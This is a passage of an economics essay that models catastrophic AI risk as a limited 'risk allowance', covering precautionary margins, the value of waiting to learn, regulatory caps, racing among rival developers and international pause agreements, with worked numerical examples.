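| Pessimistic estimate (90%) | 0.053 | 5% | 41% | 10% |
| Best estimate, bad cases included | 0.052 | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Worst case | 0.011 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

Just to keep its overall risk to the promised 10 percent, a society has to give up half of the progress that the assessors' figures seem to allow. If it doesn't, its overall risk is 18 percent.

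The pessimistic estimate does about as well here only by luck, because it doesn't account for how bad the remaining tenth of cases is. If the true hazard in those cases were a hundred times the recorded one, the pessimistic rule would still allow a total of 0.053, and the overall risk would be 16 percent. The best-estimate rule would cut the total to 0.016. The pessimistic rule's one practical advantage is that it rewards companies for producing evidence. Good evidence usually narrows the range and so lowers the charge, whereas the expected change in an honest average is zero.

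A reserve offers weak protection against large errors, but a society can lose very little by holding one if it later releases it. With ρ = 3 percent and η = 1, holding back a third of the allowance for ten years is as bad as losing 2.3 percent of every year's risk spending. Holding it back forever is as bad as losing a third. The reserve is therefore most useful when better measurements are on the way. Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Exploration and Price Paths of a Non-renewable Commodity with Stochastic Discoveries*, find that the owner of a resource should explore as fast as possible once proven reserves fall below a critical level, and not at all above it. A society might likewise pay for its most thorough audits when the part of the allowance it is sure of runs low. However, a government might release the reserve because the ten years are over, even though the measurements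 are no better.

Critics of precaution object that a wide enough margin forbids everything. This is true of the worst-case rule, because someone can always think of a worse case. Suppose one assessor in the example persuades the others that the true hazard has a 1 percent chance of being a hundred times the recorded one. The worst-case rule then allows a tenth of what it did before, 0.001 instead of 0.011. It could even forbid continuing with existing models, since a recorded state hazard of 0.001 a year from them would count as 0.1, almost the whole allowance.

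The objection is much weaker against the best-estimate rule. The same 1 percent chance lowers the permitted total only from 0.052 to 0.046, because a possibility with a 1 percent chance can add at most one percentage point to the overall risk. The rule forbids all further steps only if the society thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that even the smallest step is fatal. Anyone who believes that and still wants to go ahead disagrees with the 10 percent limit itself.

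## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting to learn

A reserve is useful mainly when better measurements are expected, and so is delaying a single dangerous step. Economists first studied this kind of delay in the case of a proposed dam on the Snake River in Idaho. Costello and Kolstad (2015) recount in *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* that a cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam even after allowing for uncertainty. The dam would destroy a wild river for centuries, but this permanence did not affect the result.

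Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people approve irreversible projects too often when their test ignores future learning. The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. If people will soon know more about what the river is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance, which the test leaves out, quasi-option value.

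### One step, now or later

Suppose an AI advance brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. It is equally likely to carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe or none, and researchers will find out which before the second period. A catastrophe would cost 35. Acting now is worth

2 − 0.05 × 35 = 0.25

on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test approves. But a society that waits can go ahead only if the advance proves safe, which gives it an even chance of a benefit of 1. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5. If it waited and learned nothing, it would face an average loss of 1.75 for a benefit of 1, so it would never act and would get 0. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, here 0.5. If p is the risk, the general formula for this example is

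E[max(0, 1 − 35p)] − max(0, 1 − 35E[p]),

where E is the average over what researchers might find. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative. People who learn something useless can simply ignore it. Nor does the result depend on disliking risk, since the example only compares averages.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule, which is that the step should be taken now only if its expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of taking the step later without new information. Comparing the expected value with the quasi-option value alone is not always enough. The table applies the rule to different losses.

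| Loss from a catastrophe | Act now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Act now |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Act now |
| 35 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 45 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Wait |

A planner who ignores learning adopts the advance whenever the loss is below 40, but the right cut-off is 30. Above 40, the planner makes the opposite mistake by permanently rejecting the advance, although it has a 50% chance of being safe.

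This assumes that the answer arrives. If there is only a 40 percent chance that researchers settle the question in time, waiting is worth 0.2 and the society should act now. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence suggest that a year's delay might well end without an answer. That makes the case for a pause much weaker, unless people use the time to make the step safer.

### Two separate charges

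The scarcity rent and the quasi-option value are easy to confuse because both are reasons to hold back. The rent is the value of the allowance a step uses up, and it exists even when everyone knows every hazard exactly. Even with no limit on risk, there can be a quasi-option value, which is the value of what researchers would learn too late to use if the step were taken now. It disappears once they have learned it, while the rent keeps rising at the discount rate.

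Some steps must cover both the quasi-option value and the rent on the risk they add. Suppose the loss in the example is 28, so that acting now is worth 0.6. The quasi-option value is 0.5. Acting now also carries an average risk of 5 percent, which uses 0.051 of the allowance. At a rent of 0.03 per 0.01 of hazard, this adds a charge of 0.15. The step is worth more than either charge alone but less than their total of 0.65, so the society should wait. Waiting incurs no rent here, because the society later takes the advance only if it carries no risk.

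Costello and Kolstad show how the two ideas interact for a small mine. They had in mind a proposed gold and copper mine in Alaska, close to an important salmon fishery. When ore prices follow Hotelling's rule and the mine's costs are the same as everyone else's, its owner earns the same in present value whenever they mine. Suppose the environmental damage is uncertain, its expected cost is typical, and scientists will measure it by some later date. The owner should then wait at least until that date, however small the uncertainty, because planning to mine then is worth as much on average as mining at once, and an owner who waits can still mine much later, or never, if the damage turns out to be high.

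The last unit of risk that a society spends each year resembles this mine because it has the same present value at every date. Most AI projects don't, because delay only postpones their benefits. So a project that only just passes the rent test should wait if waiting might bring even a little information, while a very valuable one should wait only for information that is likely to change the decision.

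### When delay is irreversible too

People who wait also give up things they can't get back. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies this tension in pollution policy. Some pollutants stay in the environment, which is a reason to emit less until scientists know how harmful they are. But money spent on pollution-control equipment can't be recovered, so there is also a reason to buy less of it until then.

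The losses from delaying AI would include lives. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, and AI might have prevented some of them. A known loss doesn't change the value of learning, but it makes acting now more attractive. If saving people who would otherwise die before the second period raised the benefit in the first from 1 to 1.3, acting now would be worth 0.55 and the society should no longer wait.

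Waiting can also remove the option to act later. The forum post *adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* suggests asking how far a similar action later could still bring similar benefits with similarly little harm, and notes that the opportunity may disappear in the meantime. For example, a pause might turn into a permanent ban. If the advance has a probability w of no longer being available in the second period, waiting in the original example is worth only 0.5(1 − w), and the society should act now if w is above one half.

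### Epstein's condition

Real decisions are rarely all or nothing, because a society can choose how much risk to take this year. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a condition for whether the prospect of learning should make people do less today. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) restate it in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Let r be today's risk spending and π a list of the probabilities that people will later assign to each possible state of the world. J(r, π) is the most value they can expect from later periods. The condition concerns the slope ∂J/∂r, the effect on later value of spending one more unit today.

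- If the slope is a concave function of π, better information calls for less spending today.
- If it is convex, better information calls for more.

Better information moves people's beliefs further from where they started, in one direction or another. When a function of those beliefs is concave, this spread lowers its average, so spending some of the allowance today reduces later value by more.

The condition gives different answers for a risk allowance depending on what people will learn. Take a society with 0.10 of hazard left for two periods, no discounting and benefits equal to the logarithm of each period's risk. It doesn't know how bad a catastrophe would be: each unit of hazard costs either 10 or 30 in expected losses, with equal chances. If it will never find out, it spends 0.05 in each period. If it will find out before the second period, it should choose r so that

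1/r − 20 = ½ × (1/(0.10 − r) − 10).

The left side is the benefit of one more unit today minus the average loss. The right side is what that unit would be worth later, which is positive only if the loss turns out to be the smaller one. The solution is r ≈ 0.042, about 15 percent less than it would be without learning. The society then spends the remaining 0.058 if the loss is the smaller one, but otherwise spends only 0.033 and leaves the rest unused.

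Now suppose the society will always use its whole allowance, but research will reveal which of two training methods is safer, so each unit of risk will bring twice as much progress in the second period as in the first. With η = 0.5, the society should spend a third of the allowance in the first period. With η = 1 it should spend half, as it would without learning, and with η = 2 it should spend 59 percent. As with a hazard that falls by itself, a high η favours spending early.

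Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither version of Epstein's condition. Several economists had argued that the prospect of learning about the damage justifies larger emission cuts now. Epstein's condition can't be used to check that argument, so Ulph and Ulph had to derive a different condition.

Narain and colleagues defend the original result. They argue that conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails one may still support waiting, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* confirms that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits between periods, which means a high η in the risk-allowance model. Nobody has measured η for AI, so it seems too early to dismiss this exception.

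### Learning from time alone

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds the dam. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption about AI.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually proving disastrous, on average after 20 years. Every sector then using it would suffer damage worth one to five times its output, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so by Bayes' rule the chance falls from 20 percent to 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. The planner, who cares only about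 average outcomes, adopts the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

With a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. By the paper's formula, the first sectors switch after about 18 years at 2.6 percent and about 9 years at 3.8 percent. So a technology that improves faster reaches the safest sectors sooner but takes longer to reach the most dangerous ones.

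This happens because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. This second effect is especially strong when the growth rate is close to the discount rate, such as 3.8 percent against 4 percent. The result may not hold for ordinary harms. If the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, faster growth speeds up adoption there.

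A society that learned about AI risk in this way would spend almost none of its allowance for a decade or two and then more each year, the reverse of the front-loaded path that discounting favours. But the comparison is loose, because spending a risk allowance brings disaster closer, while in the model the disaster comes on the same date however many sectors use the technology.

### Learning from use

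People discover some of a technology's harms only by using it. The economist Joshua Gans (a different author from Gan) makes this the central assumption of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025). In its two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society allows. Allowing every use would therefore reveal for certain whether AI is harmful.

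The table gives the best share for a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a second period that counts 90 percent as much as the first. The figures follow from the model's payoffs. (The 2024 version's formulas contain slips, and for reversible use they would put the cut-off at 61 percent instead of 39.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
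|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If society can withdraw the technology, learning is a reason to use more of it, even at a 35 percent chance of harm, where society expects a loss in the first period. If it can't, learning leads an optimistic society to hold back in case the news is bad, and a mildly pessimistic one to try AI on a limited scale in case the news is good. Gans contrasts learning through use with "lab learning", where tests can reveal harm without any real use. Lab learning never speeds up adoption, and it slows adoption if society is optimistic and the choice is irreversible.

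Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which people can observe and respond to. No one can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, so learning from use can help with catastrophic risk only if limited use produces warnings that fall well short of disaster.

It may be worth using some of the allowance to get such warnings. Suppose researchers can find out whether the advance with a loss of 35 is dangerous only by running a trial with a tenth of its risk. The trial adds 0.175 in expected losses, so testing first is worth 0.325, still more than the 0.25 from acting at once. If the trial carried more than a seventh of the full risk, acting at once would be better. A society in this position should spend a little of its allowance early, on the trials that reveal the most per unit of risk, and keep most of it until the results are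 in.

### Speed limits

A regulator may not know how AI developers learn or what they already know. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. In their model, a developer can scale a technology up but not back down, and it learns from scaling and from the passage of time. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gives gains at least as much weight relative to harms as society does. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any combination of them.

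The rule with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on the level of technology at each date, which the regulator revises as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. If a company develops the technology right up to the cap, society gets the same result as if the regulator were in control. If the company stays below the cap, it does so because it has learned something worrying or expects to learn more. Since the company is no more cautious than society, its restraint makes society at least as well off on average. A tax doesn't guarantee this, because a company that cares little about harm or expects enormous gains may pay the tax and carry on.

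This is consistent with Weitzman's formula, which favoured a price for AI risk when costs and benefits vary independently. Weitzman compared average results for producers who respond predictably to a price, while Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by the company for which it works worst. Their standard seems better suited to a risk nobody could reverse, though it doesn't count how much better a rule works with more responsible companies.

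They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this cap is the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. Both results still hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. Having no reason to abandon the rule matters for a risk allowance, because the allowance keeps becoming more valuable to later governments, which tempts them to loosen the limit. But the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so a new government that cares less about catastrophe could still have reason to abandon the cap.

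For a depletion path, the equivalent rule is a ceiling on the total allowance used by each date. Unlike the AI Futures Project's monthly cap, this ceiling lets a company that went slowly last year catch up this year. A regulator would have to restrict catching up if sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady progress. It would also have to work out the best path before setting the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

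## When rival developers draw on one allowance

A ceiling on how much of the allowance can be used by each date works only if someone can enforce it. Without enforcement, each developer decides for itself how much of the shared allowance to use. A developer that holds back can't count on using what it saved later, because a rival may use it first.

### How fast rivals use a shared stock

Suppose n developers share an allowance R and can all see how much is left. Each gets a yearly benefit equal to the logarithm of its own risk spending (η = 1) and discounts at ρ. For now, leave out the loss from a catastrophe itself. If every rival uses a fraction φ of the remaining allowance each year, the value W(R) of the situation to one developer satisfies

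ρW(R) = max over r of [ln r − W′(R)(r + (n − 1)φR)].

The first term in the brackets is this year's benefit, and the second is the value lost as everyone's spending shrinks the allowance. The solution is W(R) = (1/ρ) ln R plus a constant. The developer chooses r so that its marginal benefit, 1/r, equals W′(R) = 1/(ρR), which gives r = ρR. Each developer therefore uses as much as a sole owner would, and together they use nρR a year.

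When ρ = 3 percent, three rival developers use up the remaining allowance at a rate of 9 percent a year, instead of the single planner's 3 percent. Half of the allowance is gone after 7.7 years instead of 23. All three developers are worse off. They would do just as well with 41 percent of the original allowance if they shared it equally and followed the single planner's path.

A developer has less reason to save if its rivals will take part of what it saves. But it also expects to have less later, which is a reason to save more. When η = 1, the two effects cancel. For other values of η, the developers together use a fraction nρ/(1 − n + nη) of the remaining allowance each year.

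| η | Half the allowance gone after, one planner | Same, three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 years | 3 years |
| 1 | 23 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 46 years | 31 years |
| 3 | 69 years | 54 years |

If η is two-thirds or less, three rivals have no steady rate of use, because each wants to use as much of the allowance as possible immediately.

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) gives the classic model of this problem, in which two countries fish the same waters. The fish they leave behind breed, so overfishing reduces the stock without necessarily destroying it. Suppose next year's stock is the square root of what the countries leave this year, with both measured as shares of the unfished stock, and the countries value next year's benefits at 97 percent of this year's. The stock then settles at 49 percent of its unfished level if they cooperate and 32 percent if they don't. A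 risk allowance never grows back, so overusing it can't lead to a lower but stable level, as overfishing can.

Rivals may do better if they can punish overuse. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) lets the countries in the fish war base their catch on past behaviour and gives conditions under which they reach an efficient outcome. For instance, they might fish moderately until one of them takes too much, then go back to overfishing. Developers would find this harder with a risk allowance, since nobody can directly observe how much a rival has used.

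American oil fields had a similar problem for much of the twentieth century. Oil flows underground, and the law gave it to whoever pumped it out, so neighbouring owners drilled too many wells and pumped too fast. This wasted the pressure that pushes oil to the surface and left much of the oil in the ground. The remedy was "unitization", in which one operator runs the whole field and the owners divide the proceeds. It usually recovers more oil with fewer wells. Yet the economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found that in 1975 only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's came from fully unitized fields.

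The owners could not agree on what each lease was worth, and those with the best-placed wells benefited from the existing system. Agreement was easier before drilling had revealed who held the best leases. It may already be late for AI companies to reach such an early agreement, because they know roughly who is ahead.

### Shared danger and the prize for being first

An AI catastrophe would hit every developer, so each has some reason for restraint that an oil company lacks. But a company's own losses are a tiny part of the total. For a company worth $2 trillion, a hazard of 0.001 costs its owners $2 billion on average, while the same hazard cost society $2.4 trillion in the earlier example. Executives also risk their own lives, which these figures leave out.

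But the rewards of winning encourage developers to take more risk. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race in which teams cut back on safety to finish first. Disaster became more likely when there were more teams, when they were more hostile to each other, and when they knew more about each other's abilities. The last result is surprising because most proposals for restraint rely on openness. However, each team makes only one choice and can't respond to what the others do.

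Gan estimates how the shared danger and the prize interact when three labs race. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs acted together, they would accept it for a cut of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and only 0.005 of it arises because each lab counts just its own third of the shared loss.

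| How three labs choose their pace | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, with a prize for speed | 18 months | 75% |
| Separately, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace that is best for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose the prize's strength to make the labs finish in 18 months, so this isn't independent evidence that the prize matters so much. The split also depends on the level of risk and on which force one removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap in risk between the first and last rows. That share falls to 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent.

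*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.) When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is worse for a risk allowance than the common-pool result, because rivals use the allowance faster and also get less progress from each unit of it.

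When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in AI.

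The same cutoff determines whether extra computing power reduces the risk. If there are few firms, giving each more computing power makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic because they can do more safety work, but if there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, although it would still slow development.

### When rivals might restrain themselves

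In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms can. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety research can handle, but if either goes beyond it, both risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits.

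The table applies their formulas to invented numbers, with a constant hazard beyond the safe level. A year at full speed multiplies a firm's profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's to 45 percent. Safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. The third column gives the longest time a firm can hide its progress before mutual pacing breaks down.

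| Yearly hazard beyond the safe level | If firms see each other's progress at once | Longest delay that still allows pacing | If they race, a 10 percent allowance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Racing | None | 2.1 years |
| 0.11 | Racing or pacing | 2 months | 11 months |
| 0.15 | Racing or pacing | 9 months | 8 months |
| 0.30 | Racing or pacing | 3.1 years | 4 months |
| 0.60 | Pacing | Any | 2 months |

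The first row is the most worrying for a society with a fixed allowance, because a hazard of 0.05 a year is too small to make the firms slow down, yet racing would use up the whole allowance in about two years. When both outcomes are possible, each firm races if it expects the other to. If there is any delay before a firm sees its rival's progress, racing remains possible at every level of hazard.

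Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profits. Pacing would be easier if they also cared about everyone else. To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track internal models before release. This seems more practical than observing the allowance itself, because evaluators can test a model's capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate its hazard.

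*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a model with only transition risk, so the danger ends when both firms stop, and stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no earlier than a firm would stop if its rival weren't advancing, and no later than a time that can be calculated. With one set of the paper's parameters, the total risk by the end of the race is between 44 and 78 percent. So even firms that observe each other perfectly can go far beyond a 10 percent limit.

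Distrust can keep two firms racing for ever if each fears that the other will never stop, whatever happens. In one numerical example, news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. Neither firm ever stops if each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, two willing firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing for ever. The firms need so little trust because the example assumes a hazard of 1 a year, or a 63 percent yearly risk, which gives both a very strong reason to stop.

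Finding out sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help either. A firm loses less by stopping first, but it is also more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At some levels of trust, as detection gets faster, an agreement to stop together breaks down before detection is fast enough for one firm to stop first.

State risk can reverse the effect of danger. If the hazard remains after development stops, a firm should stop only when

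proportional gain in profits ≤ λ′/(r + λ),

where λ is the present hazard, λ′ is how much another year of progress would raise it, and r is the discount rate. (These are their symbols, so λ here isn't the scarcity rent and r isn't risk spending.) Suppose another year of progress would raise profits by 20 percent and the hazard by 0.02 a year, and r is 5 percent. With a present hazard of 0.01, the right side is 33 percent and the firm stops. With a hazard of 0.10 it is only 13 percent and the firm carries on, because it has less of a future to protect.

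Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds that in a race between the United States and China, a greater loss from catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which a country deploys AGI even though the world should expect a net loss from deployment. Smaller disasters don't deter the rivals, because they can still win the prize.

### What each remedy does to the path

In the basic model, giving each developer its own fixed share of the allowance solves the problem. Nobody can use a rival's share, so each developer spends 3 percent of its own share a year, and the total follows the single planner's path.

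Giving each developer its own share works less well when there is a prize for being first. Suppose each developer sees a 10 percent chance each year that a rival wins and makes its remaining share worthless. It then discounts the future at 13 percent a year instead of 3, and uses half its share in 5.3 years. Shares still help a lot, because without them three such developers would use half the common allowance in 1.8 years. A regulator could slow developers further by limiting how much of its share each may use by a given date. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap for each company also limits the pace, but it doesn't fix the total.

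If developers can trade their shares, as in SquirrelInHell's proposal, the total stays the same but more of it goes to those who gain most from a unit of risk. This is useful if the highest bidder has safer methods, but less so if the leader buys allowance just to keep rivals from catching up. Even then, trading might leave fewer developers in the race, which would lower the risk of each advance under Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. With only a handful of companies, one large buyer could also move the price.

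A charge on risk would have to be very high to outweigh the prize. Gan's formulas imply that three labs would keep to their best joint pace only if a lab worth $1 trillion paid about $32 billion for each 0.001 of hazard it added. The charge would be about $6 billion if the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75. These figures leave out the losses of everyone outside the labs, so a government should charge more. It would also have to raise the charge whenever the prize grew, or the labs might overspend the allowance.

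Safety rules reduce risk less when they don't also limit speed. In Gan's model, raising every lab's share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. If the labs also kept to a jointly chosen pace, the risk would be 4 percent.

Putting one manager in charge, as in a unitized oil field, removes the race. But a manager who cares only about profit has no reason to respect society's limit. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, a single firm that didn't have to compete for market share would stop at a total risk of 22 percent, less than rivals would accept but still more than twice a 10 percent limit. A public manager could follow the limit, but it would hold enormous power. The companies would also have to agree on what their stakes were worth, which the oil companies often couldn't do.

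Less drastic changes to the industry could help too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, private firms would respond to such a developer by becoming more careful. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having them share the prize. Liability would do little to deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, so it would need to apply to unsafe conduct beforehand.

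Gan finds that publishing every capability discovery immediately would also slow the labs to the pace they would choose jointly, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs usually publish late and leave things out, and publishing would give developers abroad the same discoveries.

### A developer outside the agreement

All these remedies are weaker if someone refuses to take part. In the basic model, if two of the three developers manage their spending together while the third stays out, the pair together use 3 percent of what is left each year and the outsider uses another 3 percent, so half the allowance lasts 11.6 years. Compared with a race among all three, each member of the pair still gains as much as it would from a 36 percent increase in its yearly spending. But the outsider does about 10 percent better by staying out than by joining an equal three-way agreement. To bring it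 in, the others would have to offer it more than a third of the allowance or threaten to resume the race.

In Gan's model with a prize, restraint by a single lab helps less. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals still use 35 percent of their chips for capability research, down from 50 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

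Another country is harder to bring under a common rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leading country. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and fewer are left to copy as the gap closes. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

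An agreement between the two countries must make secret development unattractive without costing more to monitor than either side gains. With Gan's invented payoffs, monitoring has to catch only about a third of secret attempts in time. But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later could catch up faster. One that begins at the start of the pause could catch up in 12 months, and one that begins two years later could do it in under six. The agreement therefore works for only 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

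Such a pause lowers the risk much more if the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. With both racing at full speed, the risk is 80 percent. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent if the first country can end that danger. If it can't, the second country still goes through its own dangerous takeoff, and the same pause lowers the risk only to 79 percent.
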